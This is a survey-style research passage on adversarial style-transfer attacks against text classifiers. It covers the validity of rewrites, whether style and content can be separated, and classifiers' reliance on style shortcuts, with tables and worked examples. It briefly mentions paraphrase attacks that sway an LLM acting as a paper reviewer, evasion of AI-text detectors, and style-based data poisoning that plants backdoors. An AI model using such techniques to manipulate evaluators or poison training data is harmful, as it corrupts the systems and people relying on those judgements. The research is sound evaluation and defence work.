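People should label the rewrites without seeing the originals or the classifier's predictions. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, did this on an unusually large scale. Five workers rated the sentiment or toxicity of each of 5,581 altered texts, and the median rating determined whether the original label still applied. Language models can reduce the cost. *LBA* (2026), which presents an attack for tests that allow few queries, used both GPT-4o and people to judge the altered texts. But SPARTA's results suggest checking a sample of the model's judgements by hand, including those with the highest scores.

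The people who label the rewritten texts also need to label some originals, because they do not always agree with the dataset's labels. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants disagreed with the dataset's label for 11 percent of the originals. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) used this comparison and found that people labelled altered IMDB reviews only 2 percent less accurately than the originals. Participants in that study also rated the similarity of identical texts, which shows what score to expect when nothing has changed.

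To separate the effect of style from the effect of rewording, the same system can rewrite each text twice, once in its original style and once in the new one. If both versions keep the text's meaning, and the classifier is 95 percent accurate on the same-style versions but 88 percent accurate on the new-style ones, the change of style accounts for a drop of 7 percentage points. For StyleAdv, this control would require a STRAP model trained to write film reviews. The simpler control described earlier, submitting STRAP's plain paraphrases, is less exact because those paraphrases have already lost some of the original style.

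The same kind of baseline makes human ratings easier to interpret. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested whether rewording a scientific paper's abstract could influence the score given by a language model acting as reviewer. People rated the attack's rewrites about as close in meaning to the originals as ordinary paraphrases, so the attack added little or no distortion beyond that of paraphrasing.

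A tester needs results for every rewrite to separate the classifier's errors from the rewriting system's. In the worked example above, labelling all 1,000 rewrites would show that the classifier was right about 760 of the 800 faithful ones, an accuracy of 95 percent that the tester could not calculate from the 220 successes alone.

Conversely, a check of all rewrites does not show how many of the successful ones are valid. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), a study of programs that detect AI-written text, had three people examine 300 rewrites, whether or not they had fooled a detector. It reports that at least 92 percent remained fluent and faithful to the topic. Even if 92 percent of rewrites kept the correct label in the worked example, only 39 percent of the successes would be valid. Staying on topic is also easier than keeping the correct label, since a complaint rewritten as praise could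 still be on topic.

Finally, studies need to report validity and accuracy for each class. If a system tends to drop "not", for example, it will turn "not worth seeing" into "worth seeing" much more often than the reverse. Most of the invalid successes would then come from negative reviews, and an overall validity of 50 percent could mean 80 percent for one class and 20 percent for the other.

None of the main style-shift experiments has all four controls:

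| Control | StyleAdv | Publisher-style news | Clickbait in six styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh human labels | Only for successful film-review rewrites | No | No |
| Same-style paraphrase | No | No | Roughly, through the clickbait-style version |
| Results for every rewrite | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scores for each class | No | No, only an average of both | Clickbait only |

Much of this would take little work to add for StyleAdv. Labelling 200 random first-round rewrites of positive reviews and 200 of negative ones would show how often STRAP changes the sentiment before any search begins, to within about 7 percentage points for each class.

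## Can style be separated from content at all?

How far style can be separated from content depends on the task. A tester can restyle a news report heavily without changing its topic. In a sentiment test, tone partly determines the correct label, so the tester has less freedom. In a genre test, style is a large part of what the label means.

### Two views of wording

On one view, style is a choice between ways of saying the same thing. Wang's survey *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (2026) illustrates this with close paraphrases such as "We could not find the right care-giver for her" and "Finding her a satisfactory attendant had us in a predicament". If the two sentences have the same content, a program can replace one with the other and change only the style. *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation* (2019) describes a system built on this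 view. The system models style as low-level linguistic features that are independent of content. It learns to rebuild a text from its content words and the values of these features, so the user can restyle a text by changing the values.

The opposite view is that different wording always conveys something different. "Predicament" suggests more trouble than "could not find", and "satisfactory" sets a lower standard than "right". *Comparing Human and Model Perception of Writing Style under Controlled Perturbations* (Księżniak, 2026) describes style as the way content is expressed, not an independent layer on top of it, and concludes that the two cannot be completely separated in practice.

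Testing a classifier does not require separating style from content completely. The two sentences about the care-giver differ slightly in tone, but a classifier that sorts texts by subject should give both the same label. *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) treats some styles as more entangled with content than others. It also distinguishes losing detail from changing meaning. Rewriting a medical text for lay readers may lose detail but keep the meaning, as when "pleuritic chest pain" becomes "chest pain", while turning a complaint into praise changes the meaning even though most of the details remain.

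### News topic, sentiment and genre

For news topics, there is direct evidence that some features of style are independent of the label. Wang describes an experiment by Mikros and Argiri on Greek newspaper articles, in which two authors each wrote about culture and politics. With all the features, a classifier identified the topic of 79.5 percent of the articles and the author of 96 percent. With only 22 topic-neutral features, it identified the topic of 49 percent, no better than guessing, but still identified the author of 93 percent.

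The researchers had to select such features, however, because even function words (words like "the" and "of") are not always free of content. Four of the ten frequent function words they examined varied with the topic.

Sentiment is a harder case, partly because researchers often treat it as a style. John, Mou and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, explain that the definition of style is vague and that sentiment is a convenient starting point. Toshevska and Gievska (2021), in *A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning*, list sentiment alongside formality and politeness, but concede that changing it might alter the meaning.

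In *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018) avoid the problem by defining content as anything in a text that does not depend on the attribute they want to change. Their system rewrote an annoyed post about "Getting a speeding ticket 50 feet in front of work" as a relaxed one about "Getting a haircut followed by a cold foot massage". Under this definition, the system may have preserved the content, because the speeding ticket was part of the annoyance. But most people would say the second post reports a different event.

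A change of tone can change a review's correct label even if the rewrite keeps the praise or blame. If a formal rewrite softens "horrible" to "disappointing", the review is still negative, but it might now fit a rating of two stars instead of one. So the same rewrite can be valid for a classifier that predicts only positive or negative, but invalid for one that predicts star ratings.

In genre classification, content and style swap roles, so style determines the label and topic words should not affect it. A genre classifier distinguishes, for example, instructions from advertisements, whatever they are about. If a program turns a recipe into an advertisement for the dish, the correct label changes, and so should the classifier's answer.

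### Splitting a sentence into a style part and a content part

If style and content are separable, a neural network might be able to store them in separate vectors. John and colleagues tried this with a network made of an encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the sentence from that vector. They divided the vector into a style part of 8 numbers and a content part of 128, and treated sentiment as the style. Besides rebuilding the sentence, the network had to meet four requirements:

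- One classifier must be able to predict the sentiment from the style part.
- Another must be unable to predict the sentiment from the content part.
- A third must be able to predict the sentence's content words from the content part.
- A fourth must be unable to predict those words from the style part.

The two classifiers that are supposed to fail are called adversaries. Training alternates between improving the adversaries and changing the encoder so that they become less certain. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of an adversary's prediction,

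H(p) = −Σₗ pₗ log pₗ,

where pₗ is the probability it gives to label l. Entropy is highest when all labels are equally probable. To change a review's sentiment, the decoder combines the review's own content part with the average style part of training sentences that have the wanted sentiment.

John and colleagues then trained new classifiers to predict sentiment from each part. The table shows their accuracy in percent. The ranges cover two versions of the network.

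| Information used | Yelp reviews | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Style part | 97 | 81–82 |
| Content part | 66–70 | 67–69 |
| None (always guessing the more common label) | 60 | 51 |

They conclude that style and content are disentangled. This is roughly true on Yelp, where the content part contains little information about sentiment. On Amazon, the style part predicts sentiment about 30 points better than guessing. The content part should do no better than guessing, but it does 16 to 18 points better, which is more than half of the style part's advantage.

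Even the Yelp result may be too favourable. John and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple classifier that can miss information stored in a complicated way, so another classifier might recover sentiment that theirs missed.

Subramanian and colleagues showed that a classifier can fail to predict sentiment from vectors that still encode it. They trained a similar network against an adversary, gradually increasing the adversary's weight. At the highest weight, the adversary predicted the sentiment with only 51.9 percent accuracy. A fresh classifier of the same design, trained on the finished vectors, reached 85.2 percent, compared with 93.8 percent when no adversary was used. The encoder had mainly learned to evade that particular adversary and had removed little of the sentiment information.

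In *Style versus Content*, Jafaritazehjani, Lecorvé and colleagues (2020) trained five sentiment-transfer networks on Yelp sentences. They measured how well a classifier could recover the original sentiment from each network's vectors, how many rewrites had the new sentiment, and how similar the rewrites were in content to the originals, ignoring sentiment words. Unrelated sentences scored 0.817 on this similarity measure.

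| Network | Original sentiment recovered (%) | Rewrites with new sentiment (%) | Content similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99.97 | 78.8 | 0.925 |
| Basic, with the vector supplied at every word | 98.39 | 66.0 | 0.930 |
| One decoder per sentiment | 97.56 | 94.4 | 0.910 |
| Ready-made encoder (ELMo) | 93.84 | 39.3 | 0.895 |
| One decoder per sentiment, with the vector supplied at every word | 91.85 | 90.7 | 0.860 |

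No network came close to removing the sentiment. Those that removed more of it generally also preserved less content, and Jafaritazehjani and colleagues infer that attempts to remove style in the encoder also remove content. This is weak evidence of a cause, because there were only five networks and they differed in several ways, but people who compared rewrites of 150 sentences also found a loss of content. The network with one decoder per sentiment produced the new sentiment more often than the basic network (67.6 against 58.3 percent) but preserved the content less often (41.6 against 52.2 percent). One of its rewrites turned "my goodness it was so gross" into "my husband was so delicious".

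Sentiment is hard to separate from content because the words that express an opinion also carry information about its subject. "Delicious" describes food, and "rude" describes staff. Księżniak cites later work by Jafaritazehjani which found that sentiment is closely tied to content, while formality is easier to separate from it. *Learning to Generate Text in Arbitrary Writing Styles* (2023) reports a similar trade-off when a program imitates the style of a given text. Optimizing for the original content can also preserve some of the original style.

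A program can restyle a sentence without storing style and content separately, so these failures do not show that restyling is impossible. Subramanian and colleagues got better rewrites by training a decoder to overwrite the old style, without trying to separate it from the content. *Style Transformer* (2019) takes a similar approach, partly because a single vector cannot easily hold the meaning of a long text. STRAP does not split its vectors into style and content either.

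### Content in vectors meant for style

A style embedding is a vector that should be similar for texts in the same style, whatever their subject. Researchers often train such embeddings to recognise whether two texts have the same author. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, point out that this training can fail to separate style from topic because people tend to write about the same topics.

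In Wang's experiments on the discussion website Reddit, one model told same-author pairs from different-author pairs with an AUC of 0.79 (0.5 is guessing) when the different authors could come from anywhere on the site. Its AUC fell to 0.58 when the different authors came from the same conversation, and so were discussing the same thing. Much of the model's apparent skill at recognising style had come from recognising topics.

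The STEL-or-Content test checks whether an embedding captures style more strongly than content. Given a formal sentence, for example, the embedding has to match it with a formal sentence about something else rather than an informal sentence with the same content. According to *StyleDistance* (2024), only embeddings specifically trained to ignore content capture style more strongly. The paper's own embedding, also called StyleDistance, learns from artificial examples in which style varies and content stays the same.

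In *STEB*, Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) compared 40 models on many such tasks. One group of tasks requires arranging texts by style, sometimes with a text on the same topic as a distractor. StyleDistance scored 44.0 out of 100 on these, and LUAR-CRUD, an embedding trained to match Reddit authors, scored 19.8. LUAR-CRUD did better at finding other texts by the same author, scoring 77.6 to StyleDistance's 49.6. Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that models like LUAR-CRUD may benefit from features that mix style with content. Such features help identify an author, but they make the embedding a poor measure of whether a rewrite changed only the style.

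### The controlled-overlap experiment

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured how much a style classifier relies on content. They used English translations of the Bible, because these express the same content in different wording. The classifier, a version of RoBERTa, had to identify which translation a five-verse passage came from.

The researchers varied how much content the translations shared in the training data. If each translation supplies different passages, the classifier can learn to identify a translation from the subject of a passage. It can't do this if every translation supplies the same passages.

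The overlap parameter α measures this:

α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S).

Here C is the passage and S is the translation. H(S) is the uncertainty about the translation before one knows the passage, and the mutual information I(C; S) is how much knowing the passage reduces that uncertainty. α is 0 when the passage determines the translation and 1 when the two are statistically independent.

α is the share of each translation's passages that all the translations have in common. If there are k translations with n passages each, αn of those passages appear in every translation and the rest appear in only one. For a shared passage, all k translations are equally likely, so the remaining uncertainty is log₂ k, while for an exclusive passage it is zero. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore α log₂ k, which makes the mutual information (1 − α) log₂ k. Since H(S) = log₂ k, the formula gives α for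 any number of translations.

Liu and colleagues trained classifiers at six levels of overlap and tested each classifier at all six. The table shows part of the results for two translations, the American Standard Version and the Darby Bible. The figures are percent accuracy, averaged over three training runs. Guessing would give 50.

| Overlap in training | Tested at α = 0 | Tested at α = 0.4 | Tested at α = 1 |
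|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9 | 63.8 | 55.3 |
| 0.2 | 88.5 | 81.5 | 65.4 |
| 0.4 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 75.5 |
| 0.6 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 81.8 |
| 0.8 | 85.6 | 85.3 | 86.7 |
| 1 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 86.7 |

The classifier trained without shared content reached 94.9 percent on a test of the same kind, but only 55.3 percent when content no longer helped predict style. The classifier trained with fully shared content scored between 85.9 and 88.6 percent at every level. An ordinary test, with the same link between content and style as in training, would therefore have favoured the classifier that had learned much less about style.

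The test passages were not in the training data, so the first classifier cannot have succeeded by memorising passages. Its shortcut was probably subject matter. Liu and colleagues assigned the exclusive passages in order, which may have given one translation more of the earlier books of the Bible and the other more of the later ones.

Test sets at different levels of overlap may differ in difficulty, so Liu and colleagues also compared classifiers in pairs. For each pair, they took the accuracy of the higher-overlap classifier on the lower-overlap test and subtracted the accuracy of the lower-overlap classifier on the higher-overlap test. For the highest and lowest overlap levels, the difference was 87.4 − 55.3 = 32.1 points. Across all pairs, it averaged 15.4 points with two translations and between 8.5 and 12.7 points with three to five.

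With more translations, the classifiers trained without shared content learned some style. With five translations, their accuracy fell from 96.0 to 52.1 percent when the content clue disappeared, still above the 20 percent expected from guessing. Classifiers trained with fully shared content reached 79.2 percent on the same test.

Liu and colleagues then used a retrieval probe to test how much content each classifier retained. They froze the classifier and took the 256 numbers it computes just before its final decision. For each of two translations, they trained a linear conversion of these numbers so that the same passage would produce similar results in both. They then used the converted numbers to search for a passage's counterpart in the other translation. The search succeeded more than 70 percent of the time when the classifier had trained without shared content, but less than 10 percent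 of the time when the content had been fully shared. The trend was the same for two translations that the classifiers had not been trained on.

The content disappeared gradually during training. At the start, the probe matched passages well for every classifier, because pretrained RoBERTa represents their content. After 20 passes through the training data, the probe's success rate was below 20 percent for the fully shared classifier but still above 80 percent for the one without shared content.

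This is good evidence that a model can recognise a style while retaining little information about the content. But the probe is linear, so it could miss content stored in a more complicated form, just as logistic regression could miss sentiment. It also tests only whether one can identify the exact passage, so a classifier might still retain the general subject.

Bible translations are also an easy case for separation, since translators all try to convey the same text. Liu and colleagues excluded very archaic, simplified or freely paraphrased versions because a classifier could recognise them too easily. The result therefore applies to fairly subtle differences in wording, and may not hold when a sober report is rewritten as a tabloid story.

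### What survives a change of topic or register

If a writer's style were fully independent of content and situation, a program could recognise the writer equally well in any text. In one experiment that Wang describes, 21 students each wrote about six topics in six genres. A classifier trained on five topics correctly identified the writer of a text on the sixth 94 percent of the time. When it was trained on five genres and tested on the sixth, its accuracy was 82 percent. The students' personal habits were still recognisable in both cases, but less so in a new genre than on a new topic.

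The loss can be much larger. Nine authors wrote in both classical and vernacular Chinese, and classifiers recognised them well within either register. But classifiers trained on the classical texts did little better than guessing on the vernacular ones, so much of what looked like personal style was specific to one register.

Another experiment used content as the misleading clue, whereas the fake-news test with reversed styles had used style. The texts were fan fiction, stories that fans write about existing fictional worlds. Each author's test stories were set in a world that did not appear in that author's training stories. The accuracy of a classifier based on three-letter sequences fell from 100 to 44.6 percent.

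Hiding content words can help separate style from content, but which words count as content depends on the test. In a set of *Guardian* articles, hiding all proper nouns raised a model's accuracy in recognising authors across topics from 70.4 to 80.3 percent, while hiding common nouns barely changed it. In a set of film reviews, hiding common nouns reduced accuracy from 64.8 to 50.5 percent. Common nouns can reflect both a writer's favourite subjects and a preference for one synonym over another.

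Wang therefore argues that no feature of style is inherently independent of topic. Whether a feature works independently of topic also depends on how the program encodes it, how it compares texts and how the researchers split the data into training and test sets. This view is more useful than a general verdict on whether style and content can be separated, because a tester can check each of these choices.

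### Topic words in genre classifiers

Lepekhin and Sharoff (2021), in *Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres*, tested whether a genre classifier relies on topic. They trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, to distinguish ten genres, and listed the words most typical of each genre in the training data. Many of these words reflected topic rather than form, such as "nations" and "reconciliation" for argumentative texts and "device" and "email" for instructions.

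They then replaced these keywords with randomly chosen keywords from other genres. Contrary to their expectations, replacing all of them fooled the classifier on only 15.5 percent of the English texts and 10.0 percent of the Russian ones. Replacing half fooled it on 2.5 percent and 3.0 percent, respectively. The classifier evidently did not depend on these keywords alone. However, replacements from several genres may not have pointed clearly to any one wrong answer, and the rest of each text could still reveal its topic.

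TextFooler, which chooses the words that most affect a classifier's output, succeeded against Lepekhin and Sharoff's classifier on up to 36 percent of the English texts and 51 percent of the Russian ones. In one case, changing "this charity" to "that charity" made the classifier label a promotional text as argumentative. The classifier was therefore sensitive to wording that determines neither topic nor genre.

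*Monolingual and Cross-lingual Zero-shot Style Transfer* (Korotkova, Del and Fishel, 2018) provides stronger evidence of reliance on topic. Korotkova and her colleagues trained CNNs of Kim's design to recognise film subtitles, European Parliament speeches and European Union legislation, which they did with about 96 percent accuracy on ordinary texts. The team then used a translation system to turn German parliamentary speeches into English in the style of subtitles.

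The translations contained 320 contractions such as "I'll" per 1,000 sentences, close to the 350 in real subtitles, whereas human translations of the same speeches contained none. Yet the CNN classified only 14.0 percent of the restyled sentences as subtitles, compared with 4.4 percent of the human translations. Korotkova and colleagues explain that their classifiers unavoidably rely on meaning as well as style, since parliamentary speeches seldom deal with fantasy or rock'n'roll. But contractions are only one feature of subtitles, so some of the sentences may not have imitated subtitles convincingly.

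The same problem affects the automatic scoring of style transfer. STRAP's score of 48.4 percent for reaching the intended style came from a classifier trained on collections that differ in subject as well as style. Such a classifier may not label a sentence about carbon straws as Shakespeare, however well STRAP rewrites it.

### What "style alone" can mean in an experiment

A tester does not need a universal boundary between style and content, but does need a labelling rule, which states what makes a label correct. Write L(x) for the label that the rule assigns to a text x. A rewrite x′ can count as a change of style alone if it meets two conditions:

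1. L(x′) = L(x), so the correct label is the same.
2. Readers agree that x and x′ say the same thing, apart from differences in tone that the rule ignores.

The second condition is necessary because a change of content, such as CAT-Gen's switch to another product, can leave the correct label alone.

The rule determines which rewrites are acceptable, as these invented examples show:

| Task | Labelling rule | Acceptable rewrite | Unacceptable rewrite |
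|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | What the report is mainly about | A match report in biblical English | A version that keeps only the club's finances |
| Sentiment, two labels | Whether the reviewer likes the film | A slangy complaint in formal English | A complaint turned into praise |
| Sentiment, five stars | How much the reviewer likes the film | A formal version that is equally harsh | A version that softens "horrible" to "disappointing" |
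| Genre | The text's form and purpose | Casual instructions made formal | Instructions turned into an advertisement |

Researchers can also use different labeling rules for what seems to be the same task. If "fake" means an article makes false claims, a sober rewrite of the same claims is still fake. If it means an unreliable outlet published the article, the label does not depend on the text, and style may be legitimate evidence of the source. A detector trained under the second rule could reasonably change its answer when the style changes, but under the first rule the same change would be an error.

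The training data matter too. Liu and colleagues' parameter can describe them if content and style swap roles. It then becomes 1 − I(S; Y)/H(Y), where S is the style and Y is the correct label. The value is 1 if style and label are independent and 0 if style completely determines the label. Reporting it would help explain why two classifiers of the same design react differently to the same rewrites.

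A well-defined result might be that rewriting casual reviews in formal English, without changing their positive or negative label, lowers a particular classifier's score by 7 points. We could not infer from this result how that classifier handles tabloid English, or how a classifier that predicts star ratings handles the same formal reviews.

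## Why would a classifier depend on style?

A classifier learns to depend on style when style predicts the correct label in its training data. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, give the example of beer reviews. Professional critics write formally and tend to give low ratings, while other drinkers write casually and give higher ones. A classifier trained on these reviews may learn to associate formal language with low ratings, and then predict a low rating when a critic praises a beer.

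Style is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its average error on the training texts. It does not distinguish the reason for a label from a feature that tends to accompany it, so the classifier uses whichever features best predict the label.

### A model with two cues

A simple example shows how depending on style can lead to errors. Suppose half of all reviews are positive and half negative, and the classifier has only two cues. The content cue, such as words of praise or blame, matches the correct label in 80 percent of reviews. The style cue, casual for positive and formal for negative, matches it in 90 percent. Given the label, the two cues are independent.

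Let c be +1 if the content cue points to "positive" and −1 if it points to "negative", and let s be the same for style. The best possible classifier computes

score = c × log(0.8/0.2) + s × log(0.9/0.1) = 1.39c + 2.20s

and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. The weights are log 4 and log 9 because the odds that each cue is right are 4 to 1 and 9 to 1. If the cues disagree, the odds are 9 to 4 in favour of style, so style wins every disagreement. Content affects only how confident the classifier is.

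The table shows what happens to 100 reviews as written, and then after someone rewrites the formal ones casually and the casual ones formally.

| Content cue | Original style cue | Number of reviews | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 | Right | Wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 18 | Right | Wrong |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | Wrong | Right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Wrong | Right |

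Accuracy is 90 percent before the swap and 10 percent after it. If each review gets a random style instead, accuracy is 50 percent. A classifier that used only content would score 80 percent in all three cases, but ordinary training does not favor such a classifier because it scores 10 points lower on the training data.

Relying on style can do harm even while style still carries some information about the label. If a share r of the reviews have their style swapped, the classifier's accuracy is 0.9 − 0.8r, which falls below the content-only classifier's 80 percent once more than one review in eight is swapped.

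With only two cues, the classifier follows the stronger one whenever they disagree. If style agreed with the label only 70 percent of the time, its weight would be 0.85, so the classifier would follow content in every disagreement and restyling would change no answers. Some real texts, though, have much clearer content than others. Suppose the content cue is right 95 percent of the time in half the reviews and 65 percent in the other half, and the classifier can tell the two kinds apart. It then follows content in the clear reviews and style in the vague ones. Its accuracy is 92.5 percent on ordinary reviews, 72.5 percent with random styles and 52.5 percent with swapped styles. A classifier using content alone would still be 80 percent accurate.

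### Why opposite directions can push accuracy below chance

If someone makes every review formal, style carries no information about the label, and the simple two-cue classifier labels every review negative. It therefore mislabels all the positive reviews, and its accuracy is 50 percent.

Accuracy falls below 50 percent in this model only if the rewriting gives each class the style that the classifier associates with the other class. Wu, Guo and Hooi did this when they gave all the real news a tabloid style and all the fake news a sober one. This lowers accuracy more than swapping each text's style would, because texts whose style was already misleading stay misleading. The two-cue classifier would get every answer wrong, and the version with clear and vague reviews would score 47.5 percent.

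A below-chance score in a fixed test is therefore good evidence that a classifier uses style, provided the labels are still correct after rewriting. A classifier that was only confused by unfamiliar wording would score near chance. Some large language models also score below chance when styles are reversed (see the next section). BERT's 8 percent under StyleAdv is much weaker evidence, because StyleAdv searches for rewrites that the model misclassifies.

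### Planted words

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, ran an experiment much like the two-cue model, but with inserted words in place of style. The task was to predict whether readers had found an Amazon book review helpful. The researchers gave 20 percent of the reviews the wrong label, so even a perfect reading of the content would match only about 80 percent of the labels. They then inserted a marker word throughout each review. The marker word matched the label in 70 percent of the reviews in one half of the training data and 90 percent in the other.

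The classifier was a small layer trained on top of DistilBERT. It scored 81.4 percent on new reviews of the same kind, but 11.7 percent when the marker always pointed to the wrong label. The same reversal cut accuracy from 81.2 to 14.7 percent in telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions, and from 81.0 to 41.7 percent on AG's News, which has four topics. The loss may be smaller on AG's News because topic words are a stronger content cue than anything that makes a review helpful.

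Two further results fit the model's prediction that a shortcut matters most when content is weak. When Grunenwald and colleagues increased the share of wrong labels, the classifier relied more on the marker. They also trained classifiers to identify professions from biographies in which most people had the gender typical of their profession, then reversed that link in the test data. Average accuracy fell to 28.3 percent for the five pairs of professions with the most similar meanings, compared with 58.4 percent for the five least similar pairs. Accuracy was 8.4 percent for telling attorneys from paralegals and 77.3 percent for telling rappers from paralegals.

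A style is harder to detect than an inserted word because it is spread over a whole text. Grunenwald and colleagues warn that their markers do not capture such diffuse shortcuts.

### Can BERT recognise a style?

A classifier can use style as a shortcut only if it can detect style. Qi and colleagues tested whether BERT can, using film reviews from SST-2. For each of their five styles, they used STRAP to rewrite a sample of sentences in that style, then trained BERT to tell the rewrites from the originals. Guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time if there were as many rewrites as originals.

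| Style | BERT's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Bible | 94.69 |
| Romantic poetry | 93.09 |
| Shakespeare | 92.64 |
| Lyrics | 92.59 |
| Tweets | 78.43 |

Traces of machine paraphrasing alone probably do not explain how often BERT recognised four of the five styles. All the rewrites came from STRAP, so BERT could have recognised those traces instead of the style, but its result for tweets, which went through the same paraphraser, was 14 to 16 points lower. Tweets may be harder to spot because they are closer to the informal English of many film reviews.

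The Bible-translation experiment by Liu and colleagues avoids this problem because people wrote both versions of every passage, and RoBERTa could still distinguish them when the content didn't help. BERT-type models can therefore detect both obvious and fairly subtle differences in style, and will presumably use them if they help predict the training labels. Qi and colleagues also showed that an attacker can deliberately tie a style to a label by poisoning the training data.

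### Planted styles

Zhou and colleagues planted styles in the training data and measured how much different models came to depend on them. They used Yelp reviews rated one to five stars and short online comments labeled neutral, amusement, joy or excitement. In one experiment, the language model Llama 2 70B rewrote each text to be formal or casual (a register shortcut). In another, it rewrote each text in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway (an author shortcut).

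The label determined how likely a text was to get each style. The share of formal reviews rose by 25 percentage points with each star, from zero for one-star reviews to 100 percent for five-star reviews. For the emotions, the share rose from zero for neutral comments to 100 percent for excitement. In the author experiment, Shakespeare's style replaced formal English. One test set kept these shares, and the other reversed them, so that every one-star review was formal and every five-star review was casual.

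The planted style is a weak cue on Yelp. A classifier that used only style, and predicted five stars for every formal review and one star for every casual one, would be right 40 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Still, reversing the styles lowered BERT's accuracy from 60.8 to 41.5 percent with the register shortcut and from 60.4 to 33.3 percent with the author shortcut. Neighbouring ratings are hard to tell apart, so even a weak cue can determine many predictions.

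BERT lost more accuracy on the emotions. Its accuracy fell from 89.1 to 30.2 percent with the register shortcut and from 73.7 to 18.7 percent with the author shortcut. Random guessing among four emotions would give 25 percent.

Zhou and colleagues also tested three smaller Llama models, fine-tuned on the same data, and three methods meant to make classifiers resist shortcuts. A2R and CR try to select the parts of a text that justify its label and base the answer on them. AFR trains BERT normally, then retrains its last layer with more weight on the kinds of text that are rare in the training data. The table shows macro F1 in percent, first with the planted styles and then with the reversed ones.

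| Model or method | Yelp, register | Yelp, author | Emotions, register | Emotions, author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 61.2 → 39.7 | 60.5 → 27.1 | 80.5 → 31.3 | 64.2 → 19.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 64.8 → 61.8 | 62.6 → 57.2 | 70.7 → 34.8 | 57.3 → 25.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 51.7 → 41.7 | 55.6 → 42.2 | 75.4 → 39.8 | 49.6 → 15.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.6 → 39.5 | 51.5 → 43.2 | 73.5 → 42.1 | 56.9 → 20.2 |
| A2R | 51.1 → 19.1 | 48.9 → 12.7 | 50.9 → 22.0 | 39.3 → 7.7 |
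| CR | 51.6 → 41.3 | 49.6 → 28.0 | 58.2 → 39.7 | 48.5 → 25.3 |
| AFR | 60.4 → 40.5 | 59.8 → 28.2 | 79.2 → 30.2 | 61.6 → 19.0 |

Every model's score fell in every column. Llama 2 7B lost only 3 to 5 points on Yelp but more than 30 on the emotions data. The larger Llama 2 13B lost more than the 7B version on Yelp, and the newer Llama 3 8B lost 25 points there with the register shortcut, so neither larger size nor newer training reliably protected a model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may also be better at picking up subtle shortcuts.

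CR lost fewer points than BERT in all four columns, although it started with lower scores. AFR did about as badly as BERT. A2R was barely affected by a different shortcut, an added sentence naming the country or city where the reviewer had supposedly written the review. Its F1 on Yelp fell only from 50.5 to 50.1 percent when that shortcut was reversed. Zhou and colleagues explain that A2R selects whole sentences and can leave out the irrelevant one. But every sentence of a restyled review carries the style, so A2R can't avoid it by leaving sentences out, and its F1 with the register shortcut fell to 19.1 percent.

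The losses shrank quickly as the link between style and label weakened. Zhou and colleagues multiplied all the shares of formal texts in the training data by 0.8 and then by 0.6. On the emotion task, BERT's loss of accuracy fell from 58.8 points to 23.0 and then to 12.6. On Yelp, it fell from 19.3 to 9.6 and then to 4.1. One reason may be that no casual comment in the original training data expressed excitement, so a casual style ruled that label out completely. After the first reduction, one in five comments expressing excitement was casual.

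These figures overstate what a classifier would lose if style only stopped being informative, because they compare a test in which style helps with one in which it misleads. In the two-cue model, this comparison gives a loss of 80 points, 40 from losing the useful cue and 40 from being misled. Zhou and colleagues give no BERT scores for the original wording in the style experiments, so it is unclear how BERT's losses divide. They do give such scores for Llama 2 7B, and when the shares of formal comments were multiplied by 0.8, its loss came from being misled. Its accuracy on the emotions was 84.6 percent with the planted registers, 85.3 percent on the original wording and 66.9 percent with the reversed registers.

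Some of the loss on the emotions may reflect real changes in the comments' emotion rather than classifier error. In the reversed test, every neutral comment is rewritten to sound like Shakespeare and every excited one like Hemingway. A neutral remark that now begins with "Hark!" may sound excited, and a terse version of an excited remark may sound neutral. GPT-4 rated how well the rewrites preserved the original attitude, and the emotional comments averaged between 4.0 and 4.2 on a five-point scale where 4 means "75% similar". Zhou and colleagues assume that a positive review stays positive after rewriting, but concede that the labels of middling reviews may shift. The Yelp results are therefore more reliable evidence, and the losses there are smaller but still large for BERT.

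### A link in the data does not prove dependence

Classifiers do not use every shortcut that their training data offer. For example, in MNLI, a standard dataset for natural language inference, the odds that two sentences contradict each other are 2.86 times as high if the word "never" occurs (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026, *UNMASK*). That figure describes the dataset, so it does not show whether a classifier trained on MNLI relies on "never".

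To test whether a classifier relies on a suspected cue, Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model remove the cue from a text while keeping the meaning, then checked whether the classifier became less confident in the label associated with the cue. Of ten cues that predicted the label in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both were trained on the same data. On two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, Ravuru and Srivastava found no cue that the classifiers relied on.

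Sentiment classifiers may still depend on style despite the film-review result. The method looks for surface patterns that a short line of code can detect, such as a particular word or a high overlap between two sentences, and it could easily miss a style made up of many small choices. Likewise, if the false articles in a fake-news collection are more sensational than the true ones, a detector could use style to tell them apart, but only a test that changes the style can show whether it does.

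### Does deception have a style of its own?

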